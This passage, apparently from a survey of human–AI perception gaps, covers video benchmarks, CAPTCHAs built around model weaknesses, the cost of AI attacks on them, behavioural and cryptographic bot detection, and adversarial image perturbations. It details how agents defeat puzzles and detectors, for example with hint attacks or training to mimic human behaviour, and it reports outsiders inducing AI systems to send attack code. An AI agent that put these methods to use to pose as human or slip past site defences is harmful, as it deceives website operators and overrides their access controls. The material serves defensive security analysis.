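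That conclusion may be too strong. Large networks can usually memorise the answers to a hundred training examples, so failing even at that may point to a problem with the set-up. The original videos were 960 by 540 pixels, but the two networks received them at 256 by 256. If the software shrank the frames to fit, it would have blurred together dots only one to three pixels wide.

Ordinary motion-analysis software can recover the shapes. Upadhyay and colleagues used a standard method to measure how each part of the picture moved, then drew the boundaries between differently moving areas onto the frames. With these outlines, Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 0% to 51.5% and GPT-4o's from 0% to 59.1%. GPT-4o identified 83.3% of the objects and 56.2% of the words, but only 3.5% of the moving scenes, where the outlines broke into fragments. An agent that can run code might do the same analysis itself.

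No 2026 model appears to have a published SpookyBench score. The project page for *Time Blindness* (2026), which advertises a June 2026 conference presentation, still lists 0% for every model. But the newest models on it are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, both from 2025. Nobody seems to have published a test of a model with code tools either.

Models from 2025 also had trouble with less artificial motion. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, a 2026 paper, tested whether models could tell which of six ways a camera was moving. People were right 98% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among eight models, with 24.3%, and four did no better than the 16.7% expected from guessing. The models also tended to miss lane changes in driving videos and answer that the car had stayed in its lane.

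A video test has to rule out shortcuts before any score, low or high, can show how well a model understands motion. *TimeBlind* (2026) checked for shortcuts by giving GPT-5 a single frame, shuffled frames or no video. GPT-5's accuracy was between 47% and 52% in all three cases, about the level of guessing, so a model could not do well on that benchmark without using the order of events.

### How long the gaps lasted

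| Test | People | Best model at publication | Best later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 94.1% | 49.7% (January 2026) | 90.5% with Python (July 2026); reportedly 95.4% with Python (November 2026) | 6 months; 10 months |
| ClockBench | 89.1% | 13.3% (September 2025) | 50.6% (April 2026) | 7 months |
| ZeroBench | No figure | 0% at first attempt (February 2025) | 23% without Python, 46% with it, in up to five attempts (July 2026) | 17 months |
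| SpookyBench | 98.0% | 0% (May 2025) | 0% (June 2026), with no 2026 models tested | 13 months |

For the two tests with both a human score and a newer model score, it is possible to calculate how much of the original gap has closed:

share closed = (later score − first score) / (human score − first score)

By this measure, models closed 92% of the BabyVision gap in six months and 49% of the ClockBench gap in seven. The BabyVision figure reflects both better models and the addition of Python, so it measures how fast complete systems improved.

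The table counts months from each test's publication, but the weaknesses are older. For example, models were already unreliable at reading clocks before ClockBench existed. Publishing a test may make a gap close sooner, because it gives developers a target and a way to measure progress.

### Why the scores rose

A model's score can rise because its perception has improved, because its developers trained it on similar puzzles, or because the test's questions and answers ended up in its training data. More than one of these can happen at once.

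Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 new puzzles in the style of BabyVision and used them to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, by rewarding correct answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Accuracy at completing flat patterns nearly doubled, from 23.3% to 45.0%, but accuracy at following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers suggest that such training mainly teaches a model to reason at greater length in words, which helps little with following a line.

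A gain of 4.8 points is far too small to explain the leading models' progress, but large companies can train bigger models on many more examples. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training after the initial stage, covering hundreds of subject areas. If the reported 95.4% is right, this training raised the BabyVision score by almost ten points without a new underlying model. The subject areas may have included picture puzzles.

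Leaked answers may also have raised the scores, though there is no direct evidence that they did. Chen and colleagues put BabyVision's questions online so that others could check their results, and many of the pictures came from the internet. Memorisation is much less of a concern with SpookyBench, because its creators released a program that can generate unlimited new videos.

New questions can help separate these explanations. A model that does well on the published puzzles but badly on new ones of the same kind has probably memorised answers. If it solves the new puzzles but fails at other simple visual tasks, its training was probably narrow. Kimi's results are some evidence of the second pattern. The five models that scored between 81.2% and 90.5% on BabyVision scored only 47.2% to 59.7% on PerceptionBench, Kimi's own test of basic visual perception. But PerceptionBench may be harder,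 and the models had Python to help them on BabyVision.

Some of the improvement is probably real. Without any tools, the best models went from solving none of ZeroBench's questions on the first attempt to solving nearly a quarter within five attempts. The extra attempts account for part of that rise, and the questions could have leaked, but leaks alone can't easily explain similar progress on several unrelated tests.

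### What matters to a defender

The cause of a higher score matters to researchers because it affects what the score shows about other tasks. For example, they may want to know whether a model that can trace the lines in BabyVision could also follow a wire through a circuit diagram. A higher score is no evidence that it could if the model memorised the answers, and only weak evidence if it practised on similar puzzles.

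Someone protecting a website mainly needs to know how often an attacker's system will pass the site's puzzle. Whether it passes through general skill or narrow training matters little, since an attacker can train it on the puzzle, as the ETH Zurich team did for reCAPTCHA's image grids. The BabyVision training run took eight graphics processors about three days, which would cost around $1,200 at $2 per processor-hour. The run produced only a small improvement, but an attacker could train on only one type of puzzle and start from a stronger model.

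Leaked answers are an exception, because a model that has memorised BabyVision's 388 answers has no advantage on a website that generates new puzzles. A leak would therefore make the published scores overstate the threat to that website. A website that reuses a fixed stock of pictures is vulnerable to memorisation, because an attacker can collect the pictures and pay people to label them.

A gap also loses most of its value to a defender well before it closes. Suppose half of a website's visitors are people, half are AI models, and each must read one clock from ClockBench. With the September 2025 scores, 87% of those who passed would be people. With the best score in the AI Index, only 64% would be, even though people still read clocks far better than models.

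A single BabyVision puzzle would have been a weak test even in January, when only 65% of those who passed would have been people. A website could have raised that share to 87% by requiring three correct answers in a row, if each answer were independent of the others. With the July scores, the same rule would give only 53%, and it would still turn away about one person in six.

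## CAPTCHAs designed around the weaknesses of current models

Some researchers have tried to restore the gap between people and software by designing puzzles around what current models do badly. A group based at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi did this after models caught up on an earlier set of puzzles.

### One group's two sets of puzzles

In 2025, Yaxin Luo and colleagues published *Open CaptchaWorld*, a collection of 225 interactive puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3% of them and the best AI agent 40.0%. In early 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that newer models passed some of those types 80% to 100% of the time. One was Bingo, in which the player swaps two pictures in a grid to complete a line. An agent solved it by copying the grid into text, listing the possible swaps and clicking on one that worked.

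Liu and colleagues concluded that such puzzles suit agents because they break down into short steps that an agent can check one at a time. They designed 27 new families of puzzles to resist this approach. People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles, while GPT-5.2, the best of six models, solved 5.9%. If half of a website's visitors were people, about 94% of those who passed one of these puzzles would be people, compared with 70% based on the original Open CaptchaWorld scores.

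### The five weaknesses

The designers chose five things that earlier research had found models do badly:

- working out how a scene is arranged, such as which reflection in a mirror is wrong
- combining information over time, for example to read text that appears only in moving noise, as in SpookyBench
- counting, where a small slip changes the answer, such as the number of holes in a shape
- remembering intermediate results, such as which face of a die is on top as it rolls along a path
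- carrying out the right action, such as dragging a jigsaw piece or clicking on red dots as they appear

In one jigsaw, an agent looked at the right part of the page but never dragged a piece, and then clicked "Submit".

Liu and colleagues argue that more reasoning does little to overcome these weaknesses. When they raised Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest, its score rose only from 0.6% to 3.2%. They also found almost no correlation between its pass rate on a family and the number of steps it took or the amount of reasoning it did. The lack of correlation is weak evidence, however, because Gemini 3 Flash scored zero on 19 of the 27 families, so its pass rates varied little.

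### Making and checking the puzzles

For 25 of the families, a program generates each puzzle and its answer from the same random settings, so nobody has to label pictures and a website could give every visitor a new puzzle. The researchers made the other two families by hand, and these contain only 11 and 8 puzzles.

The researchers made about 20 trial puzzles for each candidate family, and kept a family only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of them and people solved more than 90% of a sample of ten. Selecting puzzles this way somewhat exaggerates the gap between people and models, because a family can meet both conditions partly by luck. But it can't explain most of the gap, since five other models also did badly.

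A puzzle generator can also help an attacker, because anyone who has it, or can write a similar one, can produce unlimited training examples with answers. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 55,000 solved examples of their own generated puzzles, and its pass rate on new puzzles rose from 1.6% to 33.1%.

### Who the people were

The 98.8% success rate comes from people with a background in computer science, who attempted 268 puzzles with no time limit and failed three. They averaged 31 seconds per puzzle, but took two minutes on the slowest family, which involves matching views of a wire frame. Liu and colleagues do not give the number of participants.

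They also tested eight people without that background, who each tried one puzzle from every family and together solved 85.2%. The lowest score was 66.7%, from a participant aged between 80 and 90, and the highest was 92.6%. The sample is small, but these participants resemble a website's visitors more closely than computer scientists do. Their overall score is below the 90% that the designers required when choosing families, and at that rate about one attempt in seven would fail.

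Some puzzles would also load slowly. One of the animated jigsaws uses 9.2 megabytes of images on average, which would take about 15 seconds to download at 5 megabits per second.

### What the low scores measure

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on only 135 of the 519 puzzles because it was so slow and expensive to run. It solved eight of them (5.9%), so its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 11%.

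GPT-5.2 solved eight (10%) of the 80 puzzles from families in which nothing moves, and none of the 55 that involved moving pictures or timed clicks. The way the agent worked may partly explain why it solved none of the 55. At each step it received a screenshot and a list of items it could click on, and Ding and colleagues point out that screenshots cannot convey animation or timing. A single step also sometimes took GPT-5.2 as long as an hour.

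Missing frames explain only part of the models' difficulty. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 puzzles in which text, a rotating object or a moving human figure appears among drifting dots. Solvers choose from six answers, so guessing succeeds 16.7% of the time. Thirty people averaged 99.6% on samples of the puzzles, while ten models working through a browser scored between 13.8% and 16.8%. When the researchers gave the models ten frames per second directly, the best score was only 20.9%.

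The models could handle the page and the question, since removing the moving background raised GPT-5.4's score from 16.8% to 61.7%. But Zhang and colleagues did not give the models motion-analysis software, which had recovered many of SpookyBench's shapes. The six-answer format is also a weakness, since a program that guesses would get through within three attempts 42% of the time.

Liu and colleagues tried one kind of adaptive attack. They had Gemini 3 Pro study the code behind each family and write a hint, then gave the hints to Gemini 3 Flash. Flash's overall score rose from 3.2% to 6.4%. Almost all of the increase came from Red Dot, the family with timed clicks, where the score rose from 15% to 100%. Gains and losses in the other families roughly cancelled out. This is reassuring about most of the families, but a written hint is a weaker attack than training a model or writing a program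 to solve the puzzle.

### Newer models

GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025. TuringSpace, published in November 2026, tested models released as late as October on 125 kinds of puzzle about three-dimensional space. Some of these puzzles resemble Next-Gen families, such as working out which cube a flat pattern folds into. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%. The human score was 94.1%, from three of the paper's authors who had not helped make the puzzles. At these rates, if equal numbers of people and Astra agents tried the puzzles, only 56% of those who passed would be people.

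Astra might not do as well on Next-Gen CAPTCHAs. TuringSpace's puzzles have no time limit, and nothing moves until the player advances to the next frame. Ding and colleagues also did not choose puzzles for their ability to defeat models.

Their results do suggest which of the five weaknesses have lasted. Astra solved 85.3% of the puzzles that require imagining a rotation, fold or cut, but only 52.0% of those that require following events from frame to frame. The researchers examined 380 failures by the three best models and attributed 57% to misreading the picture, most often its depth. They attributed none to clicking in the wrong place, which had been a common problem in Wang and colleagues' 2025 tests.

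More reasoning also helped some of the newer models a great deal. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 29.6% to 74.4% and Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at about 30% throughout. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning on a model from the same line as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the small gain they found may partly reflect their choice of model.

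### What a successful attack costs

On the project's website, Liu and colleagues put the cost of GPT-5.2 at $6.02 per puzzle. Dividing by the pass rate gives the average cost of one success:

$6.02 / 0.059 ≈ $102

The chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which would cost up to about $60, is:

1 − (1 − 0.059)^10 ≈ 46%

These results assume that the website allows retries without blocking the visitor, that every attempt costs about the same, and that each has an independent 5.9% chance of success.

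The attempts are probably not independent, because GPT-5.2 solved no puzzles in 20 of the 27 families. The 46% estimate is about right if the website picks a new family at random for each attempt. If it picks one family at random and keeps using it, the chance of success in ten attempts falls to about 24%, averaged over all the families. On GPT-5.2's scores, ten attempts would nearly always be enough for a family about counting colours, where it solved two of five puzzles, but would all fail in the 20 families where it solved none. The 24% figure is rough, since GPT-5.2 tried only five puzzles per family.

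TuringSpace shows the same clustering in a newer model, Astra. It solved all three versions it tried for 58.4% of the puzzle types. If its successes had been spread evenly and independently, the figure would have been 41%.

The $6.02 figure is also uncertain. It equals the reported total of $3,122 divided by all 519 puzzles, but GPT-5.2 attempted only 135. If the total covers just those 135, each attempt cost about $23 and each success about $390. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

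An attacker would choose a cheaper model than GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50 and solved 3.2% of them, so each success cost about 39 cents. That is nearly 200 times the price of a human solving service, which charges $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs. With the hint for Red Dot, though, Gemini 3 Flash solved it every time. If those attempts cost the average amount, each success would cost little more than a cent. If a website let visitors ask for another puzzle, an attacker could keep asking until one from the weakest family appeared, so attacking the site would cost only as much as solving that family's puzzles.

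The time a model takes to solve a puzzle may have been a better barrier than the money it costs. Liu and colleagues report that models using a lot of reasoning took 16 to 77 minutes on a complex puzzle, and a website can make the puzzle expire sooner than that. This protection may not last either, because Astra averaged only 319 reasoning tokens per attempt on TuringSpace.

### ASCII art and overlapping voices

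*Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, April 2026) proposed two tests based on abilities that Chong argues people acquired through evolution. One shows a random string of 7 to 15 letters and digits as ASCII art, with each large character made of many small typed ones. The other plays a spoken question over two quieter voices, and the listener picks one of five answers.

No model read any of the ASCII strings correctly when it received them as text, probably because a language model receives a sequence of tokens, in which characters that line up vertically on the screen may be far apart. Models did little better with images of the same strings. Gemini 3 Flash did best, reading 0.16% exactly right, although its answers were on average 55% similar to the correct ones. Chong suggests that image models respond to the small characters and miss the large shape they form.

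Long strings are hard to match exactly. If a reader gets each character right 80% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all of an 11-character string right only 9% of the time. At 95% per character, it will still fail 43% of the time. Some of the failures may therefore come from the length of the strings. Chong did not test people, so the size of the gap between people and models is unknown. Chong expects that models could learn to read ASCII art if websites began to use it.

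The audio test was weaker. Gemini 3 Flash answered 75% of the questions correctly when the recording was clean and 48% when other voices overlapped, compared with 20% for guessing. At 48% per attempt, a program allowed three independent attempts would pass 86% of the time. Chong acknowledges that the test may be unfair to people listening in a second language. Each recording also takes more than two seconds to generate, compared with about a hundredth of a second for an ASCII string.

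### Illusions

*IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ziqi Ding, Gelei Deng and colleagues, 2025) hides one picture inside another and has users choose the answer that describes what they see. The wrong answers are designed to attract language models. Models of the time failed every puzzle, while 87% of people passed on the first attempt. The test set contained only 30 puzzles, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Recent models can often give whichever answer a website would expect from a person about a classical illusion, such as two equal lines that look unequal, which weakens the case for using these illusions in CAPTCHAs. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended reasoning on and off, on 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions, and collected 460,800 answers. When asked about the physical facts,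 such as which line is longer, the models gave the answer the illusion suggests between 0.4% and 13% of the time. When asked how the picture looked, they gave that answer 71% to 89% of the time, even after Watanabe had told them the truth.

Some of these answers depended on what was in the picture. When Watanabe reversed the parts that cause an illusion, so that people would see the opposite effect, the models' answers often reversed too. The models may have learned how people describe such pictures, so this doesn't establish that they experience the illusion.

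People would do worse than some models if a website asked about the physical facts of a visual illusion. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked 52 people such questions in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. The most common human answer was right for 62.5% of the illusions, while GPT-4o was right for 89%.

Pictures that resemble a famous illusion but do not produce it are more promising. When Shinozaki and colleagues used such pictures, the most common human answer was right every time, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 usually gave the answer that fits the real illusion. Watanabe found that this weakness persists for some figures. The models still gave the illusion answer at least 90% of the time for five illusions that had been altered so that they should no longer work on people.

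A website could ask about pictures like these, but Watanabe did not test the altered versions on people. There are also only a few such figures, so a developer could easily train a model on them.

### Conventional programs

A puzzle that is hard for vision-language models may still be easy for ordinary software. For *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, Fehrensen and Hubler (2026) collected ten puzzles of each of three types from darknet websites, which people reach through anonymising software. In one type, the visitor must rotate a round picture until it lines up with its surroundings. A conventional image-processing program solved all ten in about six milliseconds each. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven and took 67 seconds per puzzle. GPT-4o and two versions of Grok 4.20 each solved one, about what guessing would achieve.

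With only ten puzzles, the difference between ten and seven could be chance, but a speed difference of about 11,000 times is too large to be chance. The program's advantage was limited to geometry. On a test of finding the one incomplete circle, Gemini also solved all ten puzzles, though far more slowly. On the third test, picking out insects in photographs and drawings, Gemini again solved all ten, but there was no conventional program to compare it with.

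Models could also use the program as a tool, which raised GPT-4o from one correct rotation to ten. Gemini improved only from seven to eight because it sometimes rejected the program's correct answer on the grounds that the pieces didn't line up perfectly.

This exposes a gap in the evidence for Next-Gen CAPTCHAs. The 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA required a test to resist any program, but Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to choose their families and tested them only against agents built on such models. A generator has to follow fixed rules, and a purpose-built solver can exploit the resulting regularities, as Yan and El Ahmad did with Microsoft's distorted text. The 5.9% therefore does not measure how well a program written for just one of the 27 families would do.

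## Recognising AI agents by how they act

As well as checking a visitor's answer to a puzzle, a website can record the path of the pointer, the time between keystrokes, the order of clicks and any corrections, and use them to estimate whether the visitor is a person. This is called behavioural scoring. It could keep working after models learn to solve every puzzle, because an agent can reach the right answer in a way that no person would.

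Google's reCAPTCHA v3 grew out of the background checks behind the "I'm not a robot" box and shows no puzzle. It gives each visit a score from 0 to 1, based partly on how the visitor behaves, and the website decides how to handle low scores. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) searched about 350,000 popular websites and found one of four major bot-detection services on the landing pages of 35,786. Of these, 24,073 used reCAPTCHA v3.

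### Pointers, keys and deletions

Agents differ most obviously from people in how they operate a browser. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a website that recorded their actions. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved there continuously. Several agents pasted their text or filled a whole field in one step. Those that typed left only a few thousandths of a second between keys. The students typed much more slowly and less regularly.

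Corrections were less useful for recognising agents, because two of them, Manus and Skyvern, pressed the delete key about as often as the students did, though Manus did so before typing anything.

A classifier trained on 50 behavioural features told the agents and people apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right. When one of the three tasks was left out of training, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of the errors confused one agent with another, so the lower score doesn't measure how often the classifier mistook a person for an agent.

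Many of these differences come from the software that turns a model's instructions into clicks and keystrokes. A developer could change that software without retraining the model, so the differences may not last.

### CogCAPTCHA30

In *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in how people and AI models make decisions. They used 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology. Roundtable calls this set CogCAPTCHA30 in *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*. Ninety-seven people recruited online did the tasks, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did them 50 times each. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that sells bot detection.

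For each task, the researchers measured both the result and the process. In the Iowa Gambling Task, for example, a player repeatedly picks from four decks of cards that carry different risks. The result is how well the player does, and the process measures include how often the player returns to a deck after a win and abandons it after a loss. In a memory task, the process measures include whether the player recalls the first and last digits better than the middle ones, and in a CAPTCHA grid, they include the order of the clicks.

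Agents and people got similar results on 13 of the 30 tasks. Many of the other tasks involved moving pictures, which the agents received only as screenshots. The researchers measured how well a classifier could separate people from agents using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person gets a more human-looking score than a randomly chosen agent. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the 13 matched tasks, the average AUC was 0.55 using results alone and 0.88 using process features.

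An AUC of 0.88 still leaves many errors. If the scores of people and agents follow bell curves of equal width, then:

share of agents caught = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. At an AUC of 0.88, a detector catches about 51% of agents if it wrongly flags 5% of people, and about 25% if it wrongly flags 1%. Combining several tasks could improve on this, but a classifier that combined three reached an AUC of only 0.89, though it also had to recognise five other models.

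There is weak evidence that the most advanced models act less like people than smaller ones do. On three tasks that could be presented as text, the average distance from human behaviour was 0.86 standard deviations for a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1.07 for Gemini, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude. But each of the three commercial models came closer to people than the Qwen model did on one of the tasks. Among the freely available models, size did not predict the outcome. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, passed for human most often, in 18.4% of its runs.

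### Models trained to act like people

An adaptive attacker would try to learn from a detector's verdicts. Rmus and colleagues trained freely available models on human data from the three text tasks, which was in one way a harsher test, but they did not give agents feedback from the verdicts.

Models trained to copy people's individual choices passed for human in 42% of runs on average. Also training them to match the features the detector measured raised the rate to 66%. The rate fell to 39% when the detector used features left out of the training, and to 20% when the models did a different task.

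A website could therefore keep some of its advantage by changing its tasks and keeping what it measures secret. But the safeguard would then depend on that secrecy, and the experiment doesn't show how much an attacker could learn from thousands of accepted and rejected attempts.

### Making the trace part of the test

A website can also reject a correct answer if the visitor did not reach it in an acceptable way. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated CAPTCHAs. For eight types of puzzle, it compared how often agents gave the right answer with how often they also left a valid trace, such as a continuous drag on a slider puzzle.

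| Model | Right answer | Right answer and valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |

GPT-5.4 solved 68.5% of the slider puzzles when only answers counted, but none once the trace counted too. The same change moved Claude Opus 4.6 from first place to third.

The main results cover only models, so they do not show how many people would fail the same rules. If people pass 90% of the time with or without the trace requirement, and half of a website's visitors are Opus agents, the requirement would raise the share of people among those who pass from 51% to 79%. But few websites could accept rules that also turned away a third of all people.

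### Five commercial detectors

The company behind CogCAPTCHA30 published a comparison of five detection systems. It chose the tests and had an interest in the outcome because it sells a competing product. hCaptcha caught 0% to 16% of runs by three AI agents, and Cloudflare Turnstile caught none. reCAPTCHA v3 caught 72% to 100%, but it missed every run by one disguised scripted browser, which follows a fixed program without an AI model.

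Each pairing of a detector with an agent or program had only 20 trials. A detector that catches none of 20 runs could have a true detection rate as high as 17%, and one that catches all 20 could have a true rate as low as 83%. The gap between reCAPTCHA v3 and the other two is too large to be chance, but the gap between hCaptcha and Turnstile could be. With exactly 20 usable runs, every detection rate would be a multiple of 5%, so the rates of 16% and 72% suggest that the number of usable runs varied.

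The scripted browser's success suggests that reCAPTCHA v3 doesn't rely on behaviour alone. In Ousat and colleagues' tests, its results tracked signs of the visitor's identity more closely than the visitor's behaviour. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, also found identifying signs more useful than the defences they tested. Some of the six agents got past every defence, but technical details of the connection and browser distinguished all six from people without any record of their behaviour. The human data came from the researchers' own computers, which vary much less than those of a website's visitors.

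Detection rates alone cannot rank these systems, since a system that flagged everyone would catch every agent. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, another comparison by the same founders, acknowledged not measuring false positives. It ranked hCaptcha just behind the founders' own product, alongside reCAPTCHA v3. But it counted a run as caught whenever hCaptcha showed a puzzle that the agent did not solve, so agents that refused to attempt the puzzle, as many do with CAPTCHAs, were counted as caught.

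### False positives and privacy

Most of a detector's flags can be wrong if agents are rare. Suppose one visitor in 50 is an agent, and a detector catches 51% of agents while wrongly flagging 5% of people. Only 17% of its flags would be correct. Out of a million visitors, it would wrongly flag 49,000 people.

Agents' real share of traffic is hard to establish. The security company HUMAN found that agents made up 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic it observed in December 2025, according to PPC Land. But Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems can count only self-declared automated traffic and traffic that matches a known pattern, so such figures probably miss many agents.

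Some people would be mistaken for AI agents more often than others. A blind person who navigates by keyboard may never move a pointer, and a password manager fills in a field all at once, as some agents do. Someone with a tremor may move the pointer unlike anyone in the training data. The human data in these studies came from students and paid online participants, who are unlikely to represent such visitors well.

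Behavioural scoring also requires a website to watch people closely. BioCatch, which sells it to banks, collects 3,000 behavioural measurements per session across 17 billion sessions a month, according to Agrawal's *Guilty until proven human*. Such data can reveal more than whether a visitor is human. *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* (Luca Giancardo and colleagues, 2016) found that typing patterns helped to distinguish people with the disease from healthy people. A puzzle takes more of a visitor's time, but the website can record much less about them.

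### Agents acting for a person

Even with a perfect detector, a website would still have to decide whether to let an agent in. Blocking the agent could turn away a customer who asked it to book a flight, perhaps because a disability makes the booking page hard to use.

Companies disagree about how such agents should behave on websites. Amazon sent cease-and-desist letters to Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, and hCaptcha (2026) argues that legitimate agents should identify themselves. Fortune reports that other companies, including Visa, Stripe and DoorDash, have opened separate interfaces for agents. An agent that uses one of these interfaces does not need to pass as a person.

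Several newer methods use cryptography instead of perception or behaviour to prove something about the visitor's device, the person behind it, or the company running the agent.

### Device attestation

Device attestation proves that a request comes from a genuine device. iPhones, iPads and Macs have included Apple's version, Private Access Tokens, since 2022. Apple checks the device, and a separate company then issues a token that the device can send to a website.

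A blind signature prevents the issuer from recognising the token later. The device multiplies the token m by a disguised random number r before sending it. The issuer, whose public key is (n, e) and whose private key is d, signs the product:

(m · rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ · r (mod n)

The device divides out r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a token the issuer never saw. The website can check the signature but cannot use it to identify the device.

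The token does not prove that a person is using the device. An agent running on someone's laptop can benefit from the same attestation as the laptop's owner, and an attacker can buy many phones. Attestation can still make abuse more expensive by limiting how many tokens each device gets.

Attestation can also shut out people with old, modified or unusual devices. Google dropped a proposal to bring a broader form of attestation to Chrome in 2023, after critics warned that websites could use it to reject browsers they had not approved. By 2026 attestation was common on phones, but no single system covered the whole web. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify were developing a new protocol for dealing with bots without CAPTCHAs, but had not yet submitted it for standardisation.

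### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set out two requirements in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer must give each person only one credential, and websites must not be able to link a person's activity across services.

One way to meet the second requirement is to compute a different pseudonym for each service from a secret that only the holder knows:

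pseudonym = hash(secret, name of service)

A hash is a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one website, which can therefore limit each person to one account. Two websites cannot tell which of their pseudonyms belong to the same person. A further cryptographic proof shows that the secret belongs to a valid credential without revealing the secret.

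The credential proves that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is now at the keyboard. Its owner can sell it, lose it to a thief or let an agent use it. But an attacker would still need a separate credential for each account, whereas one worker at a CAPTCHA-solving service can pass thousands of tests.

The largest attempt at such a system is World, which scans people's irises to check that nobody enrols twice. World said it had verified about 12 million people by mid-2025, a small fraction of internet users. Authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop scanning in 2024 over privacy concerns. Government identity schemes might reach more people. EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and these could support a similar credential, although proof of personhood is not their main purpose.

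### Signed agent identities

In the third approach, websites ask agents to identify their operators instead of trying to tell people from machines. In Web Bot Auth, the operator signs part of each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against the operator's public key. Any program can put a false name in an ordinary request, but it needs the operator's private key to produce a valid signature.

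By 2026 several bot-detection companies supported Web Bot Auth, but it was still a draft standard. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria list four of the seven agents they studied as not using it. They also tested Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots, which stopped only Manus, probably because it identified itself. A visitor without a signature could therefore be a person or an agent whose operator chose not to sign.

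*aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes a test for websites that want to admit only agents. The test sets language tasks with a time limit that AI can meet but people cannot. Passing shows that a capable model is involved, but it does not identify the operator or show that anyone authorised the visit.

A request can be harmful even when its sender's identity is genuine. The bot-detection company DataDome reports attack code in traffic that came from OpenAI's and Meta's systems, apparently because outsiders had induced those systems to send it. A signature would have correctly identified the company in each case, and a website that trusted it would have let the attack through.

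## Altered images that mislead models and not people: protecting artists' work

Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an image that people hardly notice but that alter a model's output. They exploit the opposite perceptual gap from the one CAPTCHAs rely on. Researchers first studied them as a threat to image-recognition systems. Since 2023, artists have also used them to protect pictures they publish online.

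### How small the changes are

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph could make an accurate image-recognition network name the wrong object. To define such a change, let x be the image, f(x) the model's answer, y the right answer, and L a measure of how wrong an answer is. The perturbation δ is the change that makes the error as large as possible within a fixed limit:

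maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Each δᵢ is the change to one colour value of one pixel, and ε is the furthest that any of these values may move.

Researchers often set ε to 8/255. Image files usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this limit lets each number rise or fall by up to 8, about 3% of the range. People rarely notice such a change in a busy photograph, though they may see it as a faint texture in a clear sky.

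Szegedy and colleagues also found that an altered image often misleads networks other than the one used to compute the change. Artists depend on this because they cannot know which model someone will train on their work.

### Why models are vulnerable

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed that many tiny changes to an image can mislead a model because their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If all the weights have the same size w, and every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 150,528 × εw. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about √150,528 × εw, or 388 × εw. Real networks are more complicated, but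 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like this sum for small changes to have the same effect.

Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a different account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain patterns that people do not notice but that do help predict what an image shows. A model trained only to be accurate learns these patterns along with the visible ones, and a perturbation changes the patterns people do not notice.

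They defined this precisely for a task with two answers, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is a number g(x) calculated from the image x. It is useful if y · g(x) is positive on average, and fragile if that average falls below zero when an attacker can choose the worst permitted change δ for each image.

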